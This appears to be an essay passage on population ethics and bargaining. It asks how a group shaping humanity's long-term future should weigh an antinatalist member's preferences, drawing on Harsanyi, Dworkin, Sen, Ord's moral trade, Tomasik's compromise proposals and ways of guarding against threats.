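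Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities, but in a 1977 essay he proposed leaving out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everybody, so it can't require anyone to help a sadist enjoy another person's pain. In his view, the sadist still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality should be left out of the sum.

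This rule doesn't exclude the fifth member, who wants an empty world out of pity. It might exclude some of the cynics in Schönegger's surveys, if they oppose births out of contempt for people. The group would then count one person's ranking of futures and ignore another's identical ranking because of its motive. Motives are also hard to check, and a misanthrope could learn to talk about compassion. Even a perfect test of motives wouldn't help a scheme that a single sincere antinatalist can block.

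The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about what someone gets to enjoy or do, and an external preference is about what other people get. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences gives some people more than their fair share of influence. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Five residents want to swim and six want to see plays, so the theatre should win. But two others, who admire athletes but would use neither building, vote for the pool. The pool wins seven votes to six because the swimmers' wishes have, in effect, counted more than once.

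The fifth member's preference for an empty world is external, since she wouldn't be there to enjoy it, but so is the other four's wish for a civilisation that flourishes long after they die. Suppose a grand future is worth 10 to Ann, 6 for her own life and 4 for the thought of people living happily in a million years. Dworkin's rule removes the 4, along with everything the antinatalist Cal wants for the world. The group would then bargain only over how living people's own lives go, and would affect the distant future only as a side effect. So the majority can't use this rule against antinatalists without giving up its own moral hopes for the future.

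Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defended filtering in "Laundering Preferences" (1986). He distinguished limits on what a group may do from limits on which preferences it takes into account. One reason he gave for limiting which preferences count is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes may be glad if public policy ignores the craving. The commenter who raised the problem of antinatalism in 2021 said something similar about drives that people would happily lose. But this reason doesn't justify excluding a view that someone endorses on reflection, because that person wants it to count.

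### A conflict between rights and unanimity

A group could protect certain choices from other people's preferences instead of filtering those preferences. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) wrote that society should let you choose the colour of your own walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority objects. He then proved that even a very weak guarantee of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which the group should prefer one option to another if everybody does. No procedure that works for every possible combination of preferences can always respect that principle and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

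Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. As Econlib explains, society's preferences then form a cycle.

Births can produce the same circle. Suppose a clinic can arrange one more birth, for either Cal or Ann, or arrange none. Cal would prefer that no child be born, but if there has to be one, he would rather raise it himself, because he would take more care to spare it pain. Ann wants a child to be born and would most like Cal to have it, because she hopes fatherhood will change his mind.

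- Cal may decide whether he becomes a parent, so "no child" beats "Cal's child".
- Both of them prefer Cal's child to Ann's, so "Cal's child" beats "Ann's child".
- Ann may decide whether she becomes a parent, so "Ann's child" beats "no child".

Whichever option the group picks, another one beats it. If Ann and Cal both use their rights, Ann has the child, although both would have preferred Cal to have it.

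A group that protects reproductive choices must therefore sometimes reject a change that everyone would welcome, unless people can trade their rights. Cal and Ann could sign a contract under which he has the child and she doesn't, though few people would want a court to enforce it. Alternatively, the group could apply the Pareto principle only when choosing the rules about who decides what, and leave people free within those rules.

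Sen's theorem shows what may have to be given up to protect Ann's choice from Cal's preferences, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to ignore those preferences. Ann and Cal also disagree about whether births should be protected choices at all. The colour of a wall mostly affects the person who lives with it, whereas a birth affects the child. Hardly anyone would defend conceiving a child who is certain to have a short life of agony by calling it a private matter. Cal thinks every birth is enough like that one to need a justification.

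### Speaking for people who have no seat

The antinatalist's best reply starts from Dworkin's own argument. Counting an external preference is double counting only if the group has already counted the person the preference favours, as it had with the swimmers, who had their own votes. Someone who will be born into torment in 500 years has no vote, and their only influence is the little they get from the fifth member's objection, which the majority proposes to exclude.

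She can add that a rule against external preferences would have excluded the views of some of the people we now admire most. A free citizen in 1850 who wanted to abolish slavery had an external preference, and so does anyone who wants to close factory farms today. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, raises a related worry: much moral progress came from groups that organised and protested on their own behalf, which chickens can't do. Designers might also build digital minds that never complain about their servitude, even if it is bad. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's example from population ethics favours the other side, because people who never exist can't complain that nobody created them.

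The comparison with abolitionists is imperfect. Enslaved people had personal preferences, and Dworkin's rule would have condemned slavery if the group had counted them. They could also say what they wanted, and those who escaped made that clear. The fifth member speaks for people nobody can consult. Judging by what living people say, most of those she would prevent from existing would have been glad to be alive. Her claim is strongest if she claims to speak only for those who would be tormented. Their inability to speak for themselves is hardly a reason to ignore her when nobody else in the group has put them first.

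The group could try to represent the people who are absent. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that everyone affected by a decision would reach. Since these people can rarely all meet, the system might simulate their negotiations. An agreement has to leave each party better off, in expectation, than their best alternative without it.

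If we extend this idea to people who don't exist yet, the result depends on whom each delegate represents. Take again the 100 new lives, of which 99 are happy and one is miserable. Suppose every future person has a delegate, and without an agreement none of them will exist, which is worth zero. The miserable person's delegate refuses, and one refusal is enough to block the agreement. This restores the antinatalist's veto, even if no living person is an antinatalist. But if a single delegate represents a future person without knowing which one, she agrees, because a life picked at random has a high expected value. To choose between these arrangements, the group has to decide whether some people's happiness can make up for another person's misery, which is the question it disagreed about in the first place.

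### Claims against being killed

Living people can answer this view without discounting the fifth member's preferences. Ann has a claim against being killed, and someone else's moral view doesn't cancel it, however carefully considered, even if a million people share it. Levine and colleagues likewise favour decisions based on agreement partly because this stops one party from imposing its view on the others.

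A strict consequentialist will reply that victims of torment have claims too, and that a large future might contain far more of them than there are people alive now. But the living can respect those claims without anyone dying, by not creating the victims. The claims of the living and the victims conflict only if some of the living insist on creating people who will be tormented and only killing would stop them.

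Ann's claim against being killed has no equivalent for people who don't exist. If the group decides not to create a trillion people, there is nobody whose claim it has violated. Someone might still think it has passed up something very good, but that is a judgement about the world, like the fifth member's own. Living people do have other claims that concern births. Forced sterilisation violates a person's body, and many people consider having children one of the most important choices of their lives. So the case for excluding an antinatalist's demand depends on what the demand is:

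| Demand | Claims that living people have against it |
|---|---|
| Kill everyone | A claim not to be killed, which each of them has |
| Stop people by force from having children | Strong claims over their bodies and family lives, but with limits where a child would suffer badly |
| Don't fill distant galaxies with new people | Hardly any, beyond their own hopes for the world |

If the group ignored the fifth member's views about distant galaxies while counting everyone else's, it would be favouring one set of external preferences over another. The majority may still outvote or outbargain her, but they can't say she is interfering in their lives, because the people in those galaxies would be neither them nor their children.

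This suggests limiting what the group may do rather than whose preferences count. The group could rule out killing both as an agreement and as the fallback. Cal could then no longer hold out for everyone's death, but he could still bargain over how many people to create and what may happen to them. The others would still have to choose a default for births. Cal has to offer something for every restriction if births go ahead when talks fail, but the others have to offer him something for every child if births require his agreement.

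### Trading between moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farm animals suffer, while Paul eats meat and gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets more of what they care about, so both think the trade makes the world better.

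Even people with opposite views on an issue can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. An antinatalist campaign and a campaign for larger families could likewise fund pain relief for the dying instead. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) quotes an early version of Ord's idea and asks why such deals are so rare. His suggestions include that each side overrates its own campaign's effectiveness and that some people donate to show which side they are on.

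Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Suppose Cal donates to a couple's favourite charity every year they don't have a child. He can easily find out whether they have one, but not whether they would have had one without the donations. The couple may not know either. Contracts can't solve this problem, and Cal's offer also gives people a reason to exaggerate how many children they want.

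Tomasik, who prioritizes reducing suffering, argues for compromise on a much larger scale. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large animals and diversity than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could eliminate the suffering whose removal would matter least to the ecologists and keep some of every kind of ecosystem. If this outcome is worth 60 to each side, both prefer it to fighting.

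In these bargains, each side's share depends on its chance of winning, so the powerful get more. Tomasik doesn't claim that this is fair. He has serious reservations about colonising space, but he is willing to let others pursue it and hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against future suffering.

### What safeguards would buy

This exchange could work without anyone threatening extinction. Suppose antinatalists control 1% of the resources in space and the majority controls the rest. A civilisation that used all of these resources would be worth 100 to the majority. It would contain a trillion people and 1,000 units of suffering, 900 of them extreme. All these numbers shrink in proportion if the civilisation uses fewer resources. Without a deal, the antinatalists leave their share unused.

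Under the deal, they give their share to the majority. In return, the majority accepts strict safeguards, such as inspections and a ban on creating minds that can't escape agony. The safeguards prevent 95% of the extreme suffering and reduce the value of the majority's future by 0.5%.

| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the majority | 99 | 99.5 |
| Units of suffering | 990 | 145 |
| People created | 990 billion | 1 trillion |
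| Free of suffering? | No | No |

The majority gains a little from the deal, and a linear antinatalist gains a lot because suffering falls by about 85%. Both would accept a wide range of other terms. The majority would accept safeguards that reduced its future's value by up to 1%, and the antinatalist would accept any that prevented more than about 1.1% of the extreme suffering. Someone who gives priority only to extreme suffering would also welcome the deal, because it reduces such suffering from 891 units to 45, though she would still rank an empty world higher.

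The deal is worth nothing to an absolutist, because both futures contain suffering. Tomasik warns that some agents prefer a gamble to a compromise because each extra share of resources is worth more to them than the last. If someone values a brain made from an amount of matter M at M², a 50% chance of getting all the matter is worth M²/2, while getting half of it for certain is worth only M²/4. An absolutist is an extreme case, since nothing short of removing all suffering is worth anything to her.

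The majority might still be able to strike a bargain with an absolutist while giving up little. Her empty 1% is worth nothing to her while there is pain elsewhere, so she would exchange it for any increase in the chance of a world without suffering. The majority could offer to fund research into minds that can't suffer and promise to create only such minds if the research succeeds. She would have a reason to accept, but she would be satisfied only if suffering ended.

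For someone who objects to creating people without their consent, the deal makes things worse, since it adds ten billion people. She might prefer a deal in which people live longer. If lives lasted 1,000 years rather than 100, a tenth as many births would provide the same total years of life. But she would still think each of the remaining 100 billion births was wrong. Ord argues that people who consider an act wrong usually see at least some value in persuading others not to do it, so she might count this as progress, though it wouldn't satisfy her.

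Tomasik also discusses evidence that people become less willing to compromise over a sacred value when offered money, but more willing when the other side gives up a sacred value too. So antinatalists might be offended by an offer of galaxies and still be interested in safeguards.

The safeguards would have to last a very long time, and enforcement gets harder as a civilisation spreads. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Representatives from the supercluster's edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. He therefore thinks an agreement would be easiest to reach before the first probes leave. Even then, he doubts that complex AI systems would keep the same goals for billions of years. The antinatalists face more risk from this than the majority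 does, because they give up their resources at the start and then have to trust the majority's successors to maintain the safeguards.

### When trade works and how threats undermine it

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is a more realistic route to a very good future than waiting for everyone to agree about morality. Trade is easiest when people want different things. For example, those who want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation could have the Milky Way, while total utilitarians fill all the other galaxies humanity can reach.

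Dividing up space doesn't help Cal, who objects to suffering wherever it occurs. He has more to gain from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods, which satisfy two views with the same resources. Their example is a society that is both blissful and wise. A civilisation with good safeguards is also a hybrid good, because the majority likes it almost as much as one without them and Cal likes it far more.

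They expect fewer gains from compromise when each side values resources linearly, meaning that a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. If each side needs its galaxies for something very specific, a compromise may not give either much more than it would get from its own share. In the exchange above, the majority does value resources linearly. The deal works only because the majority loses less from the safeguards than it gains from the extra 1%. If the safeguards took 2%, the majority would get 98 rather than 99 and would turn them down.

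The timing of a bargain matters too. People might now be content with meeting their main needs, but once they are very rich they might want as many galaxies as they can get. They also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might therefore accept a procedure now that they would reject after learning how their own views turned out. Since anyone might turn out to be an antinatalist, or to be strongly opposed to antinatalism, this is a reason to agree on protections early. Tomasik gives a minority a reason to wait: it may get better terms if its movement grows. But waiting can also backfire, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that by 2012.

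Threats are a greater danger. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. People with suffering-focused views are especially vulnerable, because suffering may be easy to create and they will give up a great deal to prevent it. In the exchange over safeguards, someone who had never intended to torment anybody could announce plans to torment people just to get the antinatalists' 1%.

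Threats that people carry out can ruin a future even if they use few resources. Suppose they take up 1% of all resources and produce the worst outcomes possible. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its maximum, only two percentage points less than it could have been. If bad things matter 100 times as much as good things, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if we have to give up a considerable amount to do so.

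They aren't sure that a legal system could reliably do this, partly because it is hard to define a threat. For example, if Cal, an antinatalist, says he will reject every civilisation without safeguards, he may be stating his real preference or bluffing to get a better deal. One test is whether he would still refuse if nobody could offer him anything in return. Unlike a bluffer, Cal would, but other people can't easily observe what someone would do in that situation.

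Ord worried less about bad incentives. He recognised that somebody might start eating meat hoping to be paid to stop, but argued that if such offers of payment made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That seems right for voluntary offers, but a threatener can act without waiting for an offer. Refusing all threats might discourage them, provided the threateners believe the refusal. If they don't, some may carry out their threats.

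In 2018, Tobias Baumann, who also works on reducing suffering, proposed surrogate goals as another defence. Someone who fears threats would adopt an additional aim, such as preventing the creation of a harmless object, and would respond to threats against it as if they were threats of torture. If a threatener chose that target and carried out the threat, this would produce harmless objects rather than suffering. But the defence works only if threateners believe the person holds the new aim and find it at least as useful a target as real suffering.

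In his own summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. He considers trade and compromise a good reason for optimism, at least if we set aside s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He calls this "a big caveat", and for someone with a suffering-focused view, setting aside s-risks leaves out most of what matters.

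A later exchange, the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, considers a possible trade between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who would welcome very different successors, perhaps AI systems. Both groups want somebody to exist, so neither is antinatalist. But if the successors couldn't suffer, an absolutist antinatalist could accept them as readily as an empty world. People who want a human future might object that a world of such successors would contain nothing they cared about.
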